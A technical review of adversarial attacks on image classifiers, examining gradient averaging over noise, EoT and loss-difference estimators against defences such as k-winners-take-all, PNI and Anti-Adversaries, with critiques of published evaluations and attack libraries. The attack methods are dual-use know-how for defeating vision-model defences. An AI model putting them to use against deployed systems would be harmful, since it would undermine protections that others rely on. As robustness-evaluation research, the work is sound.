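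Averaging works because it gives more weight to steep slopes, which contribute more to the total rise. Taking the sign discards the steepness, so the attacker does this only after averaging.

### Why the attack discards the noise

The attack does not add any of the noise to the attacked image, because random changes would use up the perturbation budget while hardly raising the loss. The mean gradient estimates the slope of the smoothed loss at x_t, the point on which the m noisy copies are centred, so there is no reason to step from one of the copies instead.

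New noise at every step also prevents the attack from adapting to one particular sample. If the attacker reused the same m noise lists throughout, they would be climbing the average of m shifted copies of the original loss, which still has ripples. In the straight-line example with m = 16, the slope of this average typically swings by about 2.5 on either side of 1, so the attack can get stuck on a false peak. New noise moves the false peaks at every step but preserves the overall trend.

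### Why the attacker must keep the best image

The last image of the attack is not necessarily the most successful one. PGD takes steps of fixed size, so it can enter a region where the classifier is wrong and then leave it. This happens often on a rugged loss surface. The averaged gradient follows the smoothed loss, so it does not reflect narrow dips in the original loss that the next image may fall into.

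The published version of WT-PGD returns the last image, even if an earlier one fooled the network. Pintor and colleagues found the same flaw in the PGD code of four popular libraries (Foolbox, CleverHans, ART and Torchattacks). When they reran the original evaluation of k-winners-take-all, PGD found an adversarial example for 23 of 100 images but later returned an image that the network classified correctly, so the defence was wrongly counted as successful on those 23.

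The remedy adds one forward pass per step. The attacker runs the defended network on x_t without noise and stores any image that the network misclassifies. If it misclassifies none, the attacker keeps the image with the highest loss.

Attacks on a randomised defence need an additional check, because the defence can misclassify an image by chance. Suppose it gets an image wrong 5% of the time regardless of the attack. If the attacker checks once after each of 100 steps and keeps any success, the chance of at least one error is 99.4%. The evaluator should therefore classify the stored image again with new random choices and report how often the defence is wrong.

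### Two averages for a randomised defence

If a defence makes random choices r, the gradient at each noisy copy is itself random. WT-PGD then replaces the mean in line 4 with a double sum over m noisy copies and n draws of the defence's randomness:

$$\hat g(x)=\frac{1}{mn}\sum_{i=1}^{m}\sum_{j=1}^{n}\nabla L(x+\eta_i;\,r_j)$$

The average over j is EoT, and the average over i smooths the loss surface. Another random term in the straight-line example separates the two:

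$$L(x;r)=x+0.01\,\sin(1000x)+5rx$$

Here the defence draws a new standard normal number r each time it classifies an image. The slope is 1 + 10 cos(1000x) + 5r, and the attacker wants to recover the 1. Averaging over r alone removes the last term but leaves the cosine, so the sign is wrong at 47% of points however large n is. If the attacker instead averages over the noise with a single r, the cosine disappears but 5r remains, and the sign is wrong 42% of the time however large m is.

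However, this second result assumes that all the noisy copies share one draw of r. If the defence draws a new r for every copy, averaging over the copies removes both terms. The next table gives the chance of a wrong sign in each case, for a σ well above the width of the ripple.

| Noisy copies m | Draws n | Gradients per step | Wrong sign, copies share draws | Wrong sign, new draw for every gradient |
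|---|---|---|---|---|
| No noise | 256 | 256 | 47% | 47% |
| 16 | 1 | 16 | 43% | 32% |
| 16 | 16 | 256 | 32% | 29% |
| 256 | 1 | 256 | 42% | 3% |

As the earlier variance formula predicts, the best use of 256 gradients is 256 noisy copies, with a new draw of the defence's randomness for each. This option is also the most vulnerable to how the software handles batches. Programs usually process all the copies as one batch, so if the defence adds noise to the network's weights and draws it once per batch, every copy gets the same draw and the 3% in the last row becomes 42%. The double sum is safer in that case if the program runs the batch n times.

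For some randomised defences, averaging over the defence's random choices has the same effect as averaging over the attacker's noise. If a defence adds Gaussian noise of scale τ to its input, averaging over that noise already smooths the loss. Adding the attacker's own noise of scale σ then only increases the total noise scale to √(τ² + σ²).

The cost of the double sum is m times n gradients per step, each with one forward and one backward pass. With the authors' setting of 16 for both, the totals per image are:

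| Attack | Per step | 10 steps | 100 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary PGD | 1 | 10 | 100 |
| 16 noisy copies, or 16 draws | 16 | 160 | 1,600 |
| 16 noisy copies with 16 draws each | 256 | 2,560 | 25,600 |

The largest attack in the table calculates 256 million gradients for the 10,000 CIFAR-10 test images. A graphics processor can calculate the gradients within a step in parallel, as far as its memory allows, but the steps have to run one after another.

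### Are the two averages complementary?

Eustratiadis and colleagues tested each average separately and both together on four randomised defences. Parametric Noise Injection (PNI) adds Gaussian noise to the network's layers, and Learn2Perturb (L2P) learns the strength of this noise for each parameter. SE-SNN adds noise only to the second-to-last layer, and Weight-Covariance Alignment (WCA) uses noise correlated between parts of the network. The table shows robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 after ten steps.

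| Averages used | PNI | L2P | SE-SNN | WCA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 50.6% | 58.9% | 46.6% | 72.0% |
| EoT alone (n = 16) | 49.1% | 54.4% | 39.5% | 58.4% |
| Noise alone (m = 16) | 48.7% | 55.0% | 39.7% | 61.1% |
| Both | 34.8% | 47.2% | 21.3% | 53.3% |

The results are most striking for PNI, where the two averages lower accuracy by 1.5 and 1.9 points separately but by 15.8 points together. The joint drop is also larger than the sum of the separate ones for L2P and SE-SNN. It is smaller than the sum for WCA, where the separate drops are 13.6 and 10.9 points and the joint drop is 18.7. The paper concludes that the two methods are complementary, with the noise dealing with the rugged surface and EoT with the random gradients.

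The experiment doesn't establish this, because the combination uses 256 gradients per step while each method alone uses 16. An attack with 16 times as many gradients would probably be stronger even if the two averages were interchangeable. A joint drop in robust accuracy larger than the sum of the separate drops doesn't prove it either, because the effect of extra samples need not be proportional to their number.

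The paper's wider test of m and n goes no higher than 32 for either method alone. It includes settings that use equal computation, such as 32 noisy copies with one draw each and 8 copies with 4 draws each, but the paper shows the results only as shades of colour, without numbers. Two more runs would show whether the attack needs both kinds of averaging. If 256 draws without noise also reduced PNI to about 35%, the noise would be unnecessary. The separate average over draws would be unnecessary if 256 noisy copies with one new draw each did the same. In theory the second outcome is more likely, because averaging more draws at a single point does not smooth a ripple that remains in the average network.

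The ten-step limit is a further weakness. In the paper's main results, PGD without noise ran for 100 steps, which takes at most 1,600 gradients per image even with 16 draws per step. It reduced accuracy to 31.4% for PNI, 20.5% for L2P and 13.9% for SE-SNN. Using both averages for ten steps took 2,560 gradients and left all three defences with higher accuracy than this. Only WCA was more accurate against the longer attack, at 58.6%. For three of the four defences, then, running the attack for longer was a better use of computation than adding noise to a short one.

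At 100 steps, noise still lowered accuracy by a further 17.7 points on PNI and 21.0 on WCA, but by only 2.3 on L2P and 1.4 on SE-SNN. Much of the apparent benefit of noise on L2P and SE-SNN may therefore have come from stopping the attack before it had finished.

### How attack libraries implement the average

SecML-Torch, an open-source library for testing neural networks written in PyTorch, lets users add what it calls EoT to an attack with a few lines of code. This averages gradients over the attacker's own noise. The source code for its *eot_gradient* module shows that its method differs from that of WT-PGD. The module never backpropagates and instead uses the score-function estimator, which needs only loss values.

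The user chooses the number of samples and the noise scale σ, which default to 10 and 0.03. The module splits the samples into pairs and draws standard normal noise z for each pair. It adds σz to the current perturbation for one copy, subtracts σz for the other, and runs both through the network. It then multiplies the difference between the two losses by z and averages over the pairs. If the number of samples is odd, the extra one is the current image without noise, which counts towards the reported loss but not the gradient. With a single sample, the estimated gradient is therefore zero and the attack doesn't change the perturbation.

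The module's output is not scaled like a true gradient, because the module leaves out the division by 2σ and, after averaging over the pairs, also divides by the number of samples. At the default settings, the output is about 0.6% of the size of the standard estimate. This does no harm, because the library's *gradient_processing* module takes only the sign when the budget limits each pixel value and removes the scale for the two other supported types of budget.

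The treatment of the noisy copies has more effect. Before the network receives a copy, the library's *manipulation* module clips the noisy perturbation to the attack budget and then clips the image to the valid range. WT-PGD lets the copies exceed the budget. At σ = 0.03 and a budget of 8/255, clipping reduces the noise on about 30% of the values even when the attack starts from the original image. Once a value reaches the edge of the budget, one copy in each pair can't move it further out. On a linear loss, this roughly halves the estimated slope for that value. The sign stays correct on average, but the estimate is smaller relative to the random error from the other pixels.

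Like other score-function estimates, the module's output accounts for jumps but has a large sampling error when the input has thousands of values. On a linear loss with 3,072 equal slopes, the default of 10 samples (five pairs) achieves about 3% of the gain of a perfect step, and the 300 samples used in the library's tutorial (150 pairs) achieve about 17%. The default is therefore very low for CIFAR-10.

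That tutorial attacks k-winners-take-all on five images, with 100 steps each. Foolbox's PGD, which returns the last image, never fooled the network. SecML-Torch's PGD, which keeps the best image, succeeded on two images, and adding gradient averaging raised this to four. Five images are too few to measure robust accuracy, but the example shows that keeping the best image can matter as much as averaging.

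The module plugs into the library's PGD attack. In the source code of SecML-Torch's *pgd* module, that attack uses cross-entropy loss and leaves the random start off unless the user requests it. An evaluator who wants WT-PGD's averaged gradient can replace the function that estimates the gradient with one that backpropagates from the mean loss of the noisy copies. The module has no separate setting for n. For a randomised defence, it relies on the new random choices the network makes in each forward pass, so the problem of shared draws applies here too.

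Other libraries use the name EoT for averaging gradients over a defence's own randomness. The EOTPGD attack in torchattacks, another PyTorch library, does this with two draws by default. On a deterministic network, it takes twice as long as PGD with no benefit. The library's PGDRS attack adds Gaussian noise to the input, but it targets classifiers that add such noise themselves. Its default noise scale of 0.5 is ten times the 0.05 that Eustratiadis and colleagues used, and it averages over only five copies. The RFGSM attack in torchattacks cites the paper by Tramèr and colleagues but takes ten steps by default instead of one. An attack's name therefore doesn't identify which average was calculated, so an evaluator also needs to report m, n, σ and whether the gradients came from backpropagation.

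## Three attacks on the k-winners-take-all defence

The k-winners-take-all defence is a direct test of averaging over noise because it makes no random choices of its own that an attacker could average over, and its loss is rugged and full of jumps. Three groups have attacked it on CIFAR-10 at a budget of 8/255 by adding Gaussian noise to the images. All three weakened it greatly, but the robust accuracy left by their strongest attacks ranged from 0% to 31%. The group with the lowest figures also printed a formula that doesn't match its description of the attack.

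### Keeping the k largest outputs

Xiao, Zhong and Zheng (2019), in *Enhancing Adversarial Defense by k-Winners-Take-All*, changed only one part of an ordinary network. A ReLU sets a layer's negative outputs to zero. Their activation instead keeps the k largest outputs of the whole layer and sets the rest to zero:

$$\phi_k(y)_j=\begin{cases}y_j & \text{if } y_j \text{ is among the } k \text{ largest values in } y\\ 0 & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

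Layers differ in size, so the designer chooses a sparsity ratio γ, the share of outputs that each layer keeps. A layer with 64 channels of 32 by 32 values has 65,536 outputs. At γ = 0.1 it keeps 6,553 of them.

A tiny change to the image can change which outputs a layer passes on. Suppose a layer has the outputs 3.00, 2.01, 2.00 and 0.50, and k = 2, so it passes on 3.00 and 2.01. If a small change to the image lowers the second output to 2.00 and raises the third to 2.01, the layer passes on the third instead of the second. If the next layer gives the second output a weight of 1 and the third a weight of −1, their combined contribution changes from 2.01 to −2.01. With ReLUs, the layer would pass on both outputs before and after the change, and their combined contribution would only change from 0.01 to −0.01.

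When output j replaces output i among the k largest, both equal some value v. If the next layer gives them the weights w_j and w_i, the sum in that layer jumps by v(w_j − w_i). A ReLU switches an output on or off at v = 0, so it causes no jump. Lowering γ raises the value an output needs to be kept, which makes the jumps larger. A switch in an early layer can also cause more switches in later layers by changing their inputs.

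### The case for the defence

As long as the same outputs survive in every layer, the network is a linear function of the image. Xiao and colleagues argue that these linear pieces are so small that the gradient on one of them is useless for finding adversarial examples. They prove that in a wide enough layer with random weights, any change above a given size very probably changes the set of surviving outputs. The required width is of the order of

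$$\frac{d}{\gamma\beta}\,\log\frac{d}{\gamma\beta}$$

where β is the squared length of the change divided by that of the image, ignoring any part of the change that only rescales the image. For a full-budget change of length 1.74 to a CIFAR-10 image of length 27.7, this comes to about 120 million outputs, up to a constant that the theorem leaves open. Real layers are far narrower, so the theorem shows a tendency and doesn't guarantee it for the networks that the group tested. Plots of the loss are better evidence, and they do show a very rugged surface.

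Training also follows gradients, so the same jumps could have disrupted it. Xiao and colleagues give two reasons why the jumps do not. In a wide enough layer, different training images activate almost separate sets of outputs, so training can adjust the weights for one image with little effect on the others. The training loss also sums over many images, so a jump in the loss of one image hardly changes the total. The defence lowered accuracy on unaltered images from 92.9% to 89.3%. Training was slow when γ was 0.2 or less, so the group suggests starting with a larger γ and lowering it in small steps.

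This account of training also hints at a weakness, because if summing over many images smooths out the jumps, averaging over many noisy copies of one image may do so too. The loss of a network that classifies well must also rise overall between an image of one class and one of another. Dense jumps make that trend hard to see at any one point but do not remove it.

Xiao and colleagues considered BPDA, but they knew of no good smooth substitute for their activation and argued that errors would build up because every layer would need one. They also checked whether adversarial examples made on a different network were more effective than a direct attack, which is a common sign of gradient masking. They were less effective, leaving the ordinarily trained version with 62.6% accuracy, while PGD left it with 13.3%.

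Tramèr and colleagues found this check unconvincing. Adversarial examples made on one network often fail on another, and even the best such attacks typically succeed less than half the time, so they can't test a claim of 13% robust accuracy. The team thought it a more serious gap that the original evaluation included no attack that queries the defended network itself and uses only its outputs.

### An attack with 20,000 perturbations per step

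Tramèr and colleagues attacked the defence's released ResNet-18 classifiers, which used γ = 0.1. They first ran PGD for 400 steps, ten times as many as in the original evaluation. The loss fluctuated strongly, and the attack seemed to find adversarial examples only by chance. After plotting the plateaus in the network's margin, they decided to estimate the gradient over a larger region. Their final attack used 20,000 random perturbations at each of 100 steps, with σ = 8/255.

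The table combines their results with those of Xiao and colleagues, who tested several attacks on each network.

| Training | Activation | Accuracy without attack | Lowest accuracy in the original tests | Accuracy under the noise attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | ReLU | 92.9% | 0.0% | Not reported |
| Ordinary | k-winners-take-all | 89.3% | 13.1% | 0% |
| Adversarial | ReLU | 83.5% | 43.6% | Not reported |
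| Adversarial | k-winners-take-all | 78.9% | 50.7% | 0.16% |

(Tramèr and colleagues give the claimed figure for the adversarially trained network as 50.0%.) The activation appeared to add 7 points to adversarial training, but the noise attack revealed that it had removed nearly all the protection that adversarial training provides. A likely reason is that adversarial training needs an attack that reliably finds adversarial examples. If the activation defeats that attack during training, the network learns to resist only the weak examples the attack finds.

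The test set must have had at least 607 images for the result to be 0.16%, because one surviving image in a smaller set would round to a higher figure. The attack could evaluate the network up to two million times per image. The result is strong evidence that the defence fails, but it took a lot of computation to obtain.

### Loss differences or gradients?

Tramèr and colleagues introduce the attack as one that queries the network and estimates gradients "from finite differences over a larger space". That describes a score-function estimator. But the formula that they print adds up gradients:

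$$g(x)=\frac{2}{\sigma M}\sum_{j=0}^{M/2}\Big[\nabla_x L(x+\delta)+\nabla_x L(x-\delta)\Big]$$

Here M = 20,000 is the number of perturbations and δ is Gaussian noise. As written, the formula gives the averaged gradient, computed by backpropagation at pairs of noisy copies and multiplied by 2/σ, or about 64. This factor doesn't change PGD's steps.

A formula for loss differences would look similar. With z for standard normal noise and δ = σz, it would be

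$$g(x)=\frac{2}{\sigma M}\sum_{j=1}^{M/2}z_j\,\Big[L(x+\sigma z_j)-L(x-\sigma z_j)\Big]$$

whose expectation is twice the gradient of the smoothed loss. Turning the printed formula into this one takes several changes: losses replace gradients, a minus replaces the plus, and the noise becomes a weight. This is more than a single misprint.

Most of the details, apart from the gradient symbols and the plus sign, suggest that the attack uses loss differences rather than averaged gradients. Dividing by σ is necessary when comparing losses but has no purpose when averaging gradients. Tramèr and colleagues call the attack "black-box" again when they suggest follow-up exercises, and their first lesson from this defence is that attacks using only a network's outputs can match or beat gradient attacks. The sample count of 20,000 also fits, since loss differences need thousands of pairs per step on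 CIFAR-10 images, while 20,000 would be unusually many for averaged gradients.

Later descriptions of the attack use different names. Yao, Bielik and colleagues (2021), in *Automated Discovery of Adaptive Attacks on Adversarial Defenses*, attribute the 0.16% to NES, the attack Ilyas and colleagues used, which relies on pairs of loss values. The SecML-Torch tutorial likewise says that the attack queries the model without computing its gradient. The library's *eot_gradient* module works this way, but it is an adaptation, so the original program may have worked differently. Pintor and colleagues call the remedy EoT and describe it as averaging the loss over random perturbations. Eustratiadis and colleagues mention both earlier attacks only as examples of "Gaussian sampling".

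The published descriptions suggest that the 0% and 0.16% came from attacks using loss differences, but they don't prove it. The released attack code should show which formula was used. Until someone checks it, these two results are good evidence about the defence but weak evidence about averaged gradients.

### Two attacks with fewer samples

Pintor and colleagues tested Tramèr and colleagues' implementation of the defence on 100 images. They first followed the original style of evaluation, with 50 steps of PGD, and measured 67% robust accuracy. They then averaged over 2,000 noise samples with σ = 8/255, kept the best image instead of the last, and ran more steps. Together, these changes reduced robust accuracy to 9%.

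The 9% partly reflects a limit of the attack, since their own checks show that it could still improve. On 6% of the images, the loss was still changing noticeably near the end of the attack. Even when they removed the budget, the attack failed on two of ten images.

Eustratiadis and colleagues used WT-PGD with 16 noisy copies and σ = 0.05. Of the three attack descriptions, only theirs clearly specifies backpropagation at every copy. They tested the defence on three image datasets, including CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes, and Imagenette, which has ten classes of larger photographs.

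| Images | Network | PGD, 10 steps | With averaging, 10 steps | PGD, 100 steps | With averaging, 100 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | ResNet-18 | 58.0% | 33.1% | 48.2% | 30.7% |
| CIFAR-100 | ResNet-18 | 44.3% | 24.1% | 37.5% | 15.3% |
| CIFAR-100 | Wide ResNet-34-10 | 60.2% | 46.1% | 51.3% | 34.4% |
| Imagenette | Wide ResNet-34-10 | 55.7% | 33.6% | 52.0% | 28.3% |

These results support averaging more clearly than the same group's results on randomised defences. In every row, ten steps with averaging reduced accuracy further than 100 steps without it, using a similar number of gradients per image (160 against 100). On CIFAR-10 the difference is 15 points. Running PGD ten times longer lowered accuracy by only 10 points, so the extra 60 gradients are unlikely to explain that difference.

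Averaging also helped two other gradient attacks on the CIFAR-10 network. It lowered accuracy from 55.3% to 43.0% for an attack that uses a form of momentum, and from 46.9% to 38.9% for one that reduces the variation between successive gradients. It helped ZOO less, lowering accuracy from 70.2% to 64.5%. ZOO's result isn't evidence against the method that Tramèr and colleagues probably used, because ZOO compares images that differ very little, while noise of 8/255 on every pixel value crosses many plateaus.

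### Why the results differ so much

The next table shows the three attacks on CIFAR-10. It uses the adversarially trained network from Tramèr and colleagues because the networks in the other two papers were probably adversarially trained too. Both kept far more accuracy under plain PGD than the 13% kept by the ordinarily trained version. The SecML-Torch tutorial also loads its network from Pintor's repository, where it is labelled as adversarially trained in the name of the weights file.

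| | Tramèr and colleagues | Pintor and colleagues | Eustratiadis and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Samples per step | 20,000 | 2,000 | 16 |
| Noise scale | 8/255 | 8/255 | 0.05 on "normalized" images |
| Estimator | Probably loss differences | Described as EoT | Averaged gradient |
| Image returned | Not stated | Best | Last |
| Accuracy left | 0.16% | 9% | 30.7% |

Chance alone does not explain the differences. With 100 images, a measured 9% is compatible with a true figure of roughly 4% to 16%, a range that excludes both 0.16% and 30.7%.

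The number of samples is the obvious explanation, since accuracy falls as it rises, but no group varied it on this defence while keeping everything else fixed. Eustratiadis and colleagues varied it only on the four randomised defences. Their CIFAR-10 result also fell by just 2.4 points when they ran the attack with averaging for 100 steps instead of ten. If random error were the only obstacle, the longer attack should have gained more. This isn't decisive, because their step size of 0.01 is about a third of the budget, so even a few wrong signs at the end noticeably weaken the final image.

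Yao and colleagues offer indirect evidence that more computation makes attacks on this defence stronger. They ran a program that searches for good attacks on an adversarially trained k-winners-take-all network, with a perturbation budget of 4/255. When each attack was limited to three seconds per image, the best combination left 63.56% accuracy, compared with 17.70% when the limit was 30 seconds. The program could also choose different kinds of attack when it had more time, so this result doesn't isolate the effect of the number of noise samples.

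The choice of image to return clearly made a difference. If Pintor and colleagues had changed nothing except to keep the 23 adversarial examples that PGD found and then lost, the 67% would have fallen to 44%. Averaging and extra steps together account for the other 35 of the 58 points they gained, and the paper doesn't separate the two. AutoPGD, run here without noise, reached 35% with one loss function and 28% with another. WT-PGD as published returns the last image, so the 30.7% may also include images on which the attack had succeeded at an earlier step. Eustratiadis and colleagues do not report how many.

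The estimator could matter because backpropagation misses the jumps, which does most harm when they oppose the slopes. For this activation, however, slopes and jumps tend to agree. Suppose that output j overtakes output i as the image moves in some direction. Then j must be rising faster than i, so its slope s_j is larger than s_i. The mean of the next layer's slopes just before and just after the switch is

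$$\tfrac12(w_is_i+w_js_j)=\tfrac14(w_i+w_j)(s_i+s_j)+\tfrac14(w_j-w_i)(s_j-s_i)$$

The jump is v(w_j − w_i), and v is normally positive. The last term above always has the same sign as the jump, because s_j − s_i is positive. The other term can have either sign, and it averages out over many switches if the weights and slopes are unrelated. In the example with four outputs, the second output was falling and the third was rising, so the next layer's sum fell on both sides of the switch and also jumped down at the switch.

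This argument covers a single switch and a linear next layer, so it doesn't guarantee agreement in a deep network. But it may explain why averaged gradients work at all on this defence, when they fail completely on the earlier example, where slopes and jumps oppose each other. The averaged gradient still misses the jumps, which could make it less accurate than loss differences and might account for part of the gap between 30.7% and 0.16%. None of the three papers compares the two estimators on the same network.

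Differences between trained networks are just as hard to rule out. Eustratiadis and colleagues retrained the randomised defences they tested but do not say where their k-winners-take-all networks came from. Even ordinary PGD gave different results: 51.4% for Xiao and colleagues, 67% for Pintor and colleagues, and 58.0% or 48.2%, depending on the number of steps, for Eustratiadis and colleagues. Part of this variation comes from the attack settings and from the small number of images that Pintor and colleagues used.

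The defence also fails without averaging over noise. Yao and colleagues ran AutoAttack, a standard set of four attacks, on an adversarially trained version at 8/255 and measured 5.40% robust accuracy. Their search program reached 2.31% even without NES among its options. AutoAttack includes two versions of AutoPGD, which were much weaker when Pintor and colleagues ran them separately. It also includes Square Attack, a random search that uses only the network's outputs. If the two groups attacked similar networks, Square Attack probably found many of the additional adversarial examples, because a search that compares losses can use the jumps in the loss.

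One experiment could distinguish between most of these explanations. An evaluator would take the released adversarially trained network, keep the best image in every run, and apply both estimators at σ = 8/255 with 16, 256, 2,000 and 20,000 samples. If accuracy under the averaged gradient approached 0% as the samples increased, the small sample used by Eustratiadis and colleagues would be the likely cause of their higher figure. If it levelled off well above the result for loss differences, the missing jumps would be the better explanation. If accuracy was already far below 30.7% with 16 averaged gradients, the cause would be the trained network, the noise scale or the choice of the last image.

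## Results against other defences

Besides k-winners-take-all, Eustratiadis and colleagues attacked five defences, and all five had lower robust accuracy when the attack included noise. It is less clear how much of the drop the noise caused, because the attack with noise also used many more gradients. Other groups have attacked some of the same defences without noise, and their results help to separate the effect of the noise from that of the extra gradients.

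### Four randomised defences and one fixed one

Four of the defences are PNI, Learn2Perturb (L2P), SE-SNN and weight-covariance alignment (WCA), which all add Gaussian noise inside the network. PNI, for example, replaces each weight or layer output v with

$$\tilde v=v+c\,\eta,\qquad \eta\sim\mathcal{N}(0,s^2)$$

where s is the standard deviation of the values in that layer and training learns the multiplier c. The other three vary where the noise goes and how training sets it. WCA is an earlier proposal by Eustratiadis and the same co-authors. Training would normally shrink the noise towards zero because noise raises the loss, so all four defences reward the network for keeping it.

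The Anti-Adversaries defence, from *Combating Adversaries with Anti-Adversaries* (2021), moves each image slightly in the direction that makes the classifier more confident in its own prediction, then classifies the moved image. The defence is deterministic and needs no extra training.

The table shows robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 at a budget of 8/255. The averaging attack used 16 noisy copies per step and, for the randomised defences, sampled the defence's randomness 16 times for each copy.

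| Defence | PGD, 10 steps | With averaging, 10 steps | PGD, 100 steps | With averaging, 100 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PNI | 49.4% | 34.8% | 31.4% | 13.7% |
| L2P | 56.1% | 47.2% | 20.5% | 18.2% |
| SE-SNN | 39.8% | 21.3% | 13.9% | 12.5% |
| WCA | 61.7% | 53.3% | 58.6% | 37.6% |
| Anti-Adversaries | 63.2% | 43.9% | 43.6% | 25.9% |

The two smallest gains, 1.4 and 2.3 points at 100 steps, may be due to chance. The same paper's separate test of the two averages includes ten steps of PGD with 16 draws and no added noise. This is probably the same attack as in the first column, but the results differ by 0.3 to 3.3 points.

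### Longer attacks against smoother ones

On CIFAR-10, 100 steps of plain PGD did at least as well as ten steps with averaging on every defence except WCA. The gap was largest on L2P, at 27 points, and the two attacks tied on Anti-Adversaries. The 100-step attack also took less computation.

This pattern does not hold for the other images and networks that Eustratiadis and colleagues tested. Each cell in the next table gives the accuracy after 100 plain steps, followed by the accuracy after ten steps with averaging.

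| Defence | CIFAR-10, ResNet-18 | CIFAR-100, ResNet-18 | CIFAR-100, Wide ResNet | Imagenette, Wide ResNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PNI | 31.4%, 34.8% | 10.1%, 17.9% | 48.4%, 32.5% | 42.3%, 39.6% |
| L2P | 20.5%, 47.2% | 18.4%, 11.5% | 40.0%, 32.4% | 42.4%, 46.9% |
| SE-SNN | 13.9%, 21.3% | 15.9%, 8.0% | 46.0%, 34.9% | 41.1%, 22.9% |
| WCA | 58.6%, 53.3% | 39.0%, 27.4% | 56.7%, 54.5% | 50.3%, 51.0% |
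| Anti-Adversaries | 43.6%, 43.9% | 43.6%, 29.6% | 62.4%, 59.2% | 57.1%, 44.8% |

On datasets other than CIFAR-10, the short attack with averaging did better in 12 of the 15 comparisons, sometimes by more than ten points. The clearest evidence comes from Anti-Adversaries, because this defence has no randomness to average over and the two attacks used similar numbers of gradients (160 with averaging and 100 without). Against it, averaging gained nothing on CIFAR-10, but it gained 14 points on CIFAR-100 with the smaller network and 12 points on Imagenette. For the randomised defences, part of the gain could come from sampling the defence's own randomness more times.

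Some of the figures are odd and call for caution. On CIFAR-100 with the wide network, SE-SNN's accuracy was 44.6% after ten steps of plain PGD and 46.0% after 100. A longer attack should not do worse unless it returns its last image instead of its best one. The paper also gives the same figure for Anti-Adversaries under 100 steps of plain PGD on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, although CIFAR-100 has ten times as many classes.

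### Imagenette and an attack without gradients

At 100 steps on Imagenette, averaging lowered the accuracy of all five defences by 15 to 19 points. L2P and SE-SNN, whose accuracy had hardly changed on CIFAR-10, lost as much as the others.

Eustratiadis and colleagues also added noise to the ZOO attack, which compares network outputs to estimate the slope and curvature of the loss along single pixel values. The modified attack computes ZOO's next change to the image at each noisy copy of it, then applies the average. The table gives both sets of results for Imagenette.

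| Defence | PGD, 100 steps | With averaging, 100 steps | ZOO | ZOO with averaging |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PNI | 42.3% | 24.3% | 59.2% | 41.0% |
| L2P | 42.4% | 23.2% | 65.8% | 54.3% |
| SE-SNN | 41.1% | 21.7% | 49.8% | 37.6% |
| WCA | 50.3% | 35.6% | 72.3% | 61.9% |
| Anti-Adversaries | 57.1% | 39.4% | 77.9% | 60.6% |

On CIFAR-10, the gains for ZOO were smaller, between 6 and 15 points. With averaging, ZOO needs at least 16 times as many queries, and the paper includes no run of plain ZOO with that many.

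On Imagenette, all five defences had lower accuracy under ZOO with averaging than under ten steps of plain PGD, which is a common sign of gradient masking. But ten steps were also too few, since plain PGD with 100 steps lowered accuracy more than ZOO with averaging did on L2P, WCA and Anti-Adversaries.

### A defence whose true robustness is known

Anti-Adversaries is a useful test case because there is an argument for what the right answer should be. If ŷ is the class that the classifier predicts for x, the defence starts from γ₀ = 0 and repeats

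$$\gamma_{k+1}=\gamma_k-\beta\,\mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla L(x+\gamma_k,\hat y)\big)$$

for a small step size β. After K steps it classifies x + γ_K. Croce, Gowal and colleagues (2022), in *Evaluating the Adversarial Robustness of Adaptive Test-time Defenses*, point out that making a classifier more confident of its prediction almost never changes that prediction. An image that fools the original classifier therefore fools the defended one too. The defence can't add any real robustness, and any apparent gain comes from the failure of the attack.

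Their experiments support this. They used a CIFAR-10 network with strong adversarial training, for which the defence's developers had reported 79.2% robust accuracy. RayS, an attack that sees only the predicted class, reduced accuracy to 66.6% with 10,000 queries, both with and without the defence. Adversarial examples made on the undefended network with AutoPGD reduced accuracy to 63.7% on both versions. The developers had also tried a label-only attack, but it only lowered accuracy from 88.0% to 86.0% on both versions. Croce and colleagues suspect that the developers misused the attack or stopped it too early.

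The 25.9% that Eustratiadis and colleagues reached is much lower than 63.7%, but the underlying networks differ, so the gap doesn't show that averaging is the stronger attack. If adding the defence leaves robustness unchanged, the ResNet-18 they defended can't have had more than 25.9% robust accuracy on its own. Standard adversarial training usually gives a CIFAR-10 network more than 40%, so theirs probably did not have it. If the network was trained ordinarily, its robust accuracy was close to zero and averaging removed only part of the masking. An attacker could then have removed the rest by attacking the network without the extra step, using one gradient per attack step. The paper's tables don't include results for the undefended network, which would settle this.

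The two groups also disagree about why gradient attacks fail. Eustratiadis and colleagues blame jumps in the loss, while Croce and colleagues blame a flat loss and the resulting numerical errors. The formula can cause both problems. The sign function makes γ jump whenever a derivative changes sign, and raising the confidence flattens the cross-entropy. Since the derivative of the sign function is zero almost everywhere, backpropagation treats γ as fixed and returns the underlying network's gradient at the moved image. That gradient is useful unless the network is so confident that the gradient rounds to zero, in which case averaging doesn't help.

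### PNI with and without its noise

In *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security*, Popovic, Paudel and colleagues (2022) independently tested PNI and included the undefended network. They trained ResNet-50 networks on 100 ImageNet classes, all with adversarial training and some with PNI. They attacked with ten steps of PGD and five restarts, averaging over 25 draws of the defence's own noise and adding no noise to the image.

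At a budget of 4/255, the network without PNI kept 50.9% accuracy. The standard form of PNI appeared to raise this to 60.6%, but accuracy fell to 44.5% when the attack averaged gradients, so the defence had made the network less robust. The same happened with all five variants of PNI at both budgets tested, and with three variants on a vision transformer, where averaging over five draws was enough.

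PNI had passed a common checklist for gradient masking. Its warning signs include single-step attacks beating iterative ones and random sampling finding adversarial examples that the attack missed. Popovic and colleagues conclude that passing the checklist doesn't rule out masking.

Their result also makes it less likely that attacks on PNI generally need added noise. On CIFAR-10, averaging over 16 draws without added noise had lowered PNI's accuracy by only 1.5 points, which made the noise look essential. Here, averaging over 25 draws without it lowered accuracy by 16 points. The two results can both be right, because the images, networks and budgets all differ.

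### Random input transformations

Pintor and colleagues re-tested a defence that applies a random geometric transformation to each image before classifying it. The loss near an image varied so much that their unstable-predictions indicator reached its maximum of 100% on all ten images checked, compared with an average of 41% for k-winners-take-all. The defence kept 32% robust accuracy on 100 images against ten steps of PGD, in the style of the original evaluation. Robust accuracy fell to 0% when the attack averaged gradients over 200 noise samples at σ = 8/255, took more steps and kept the best image it found.

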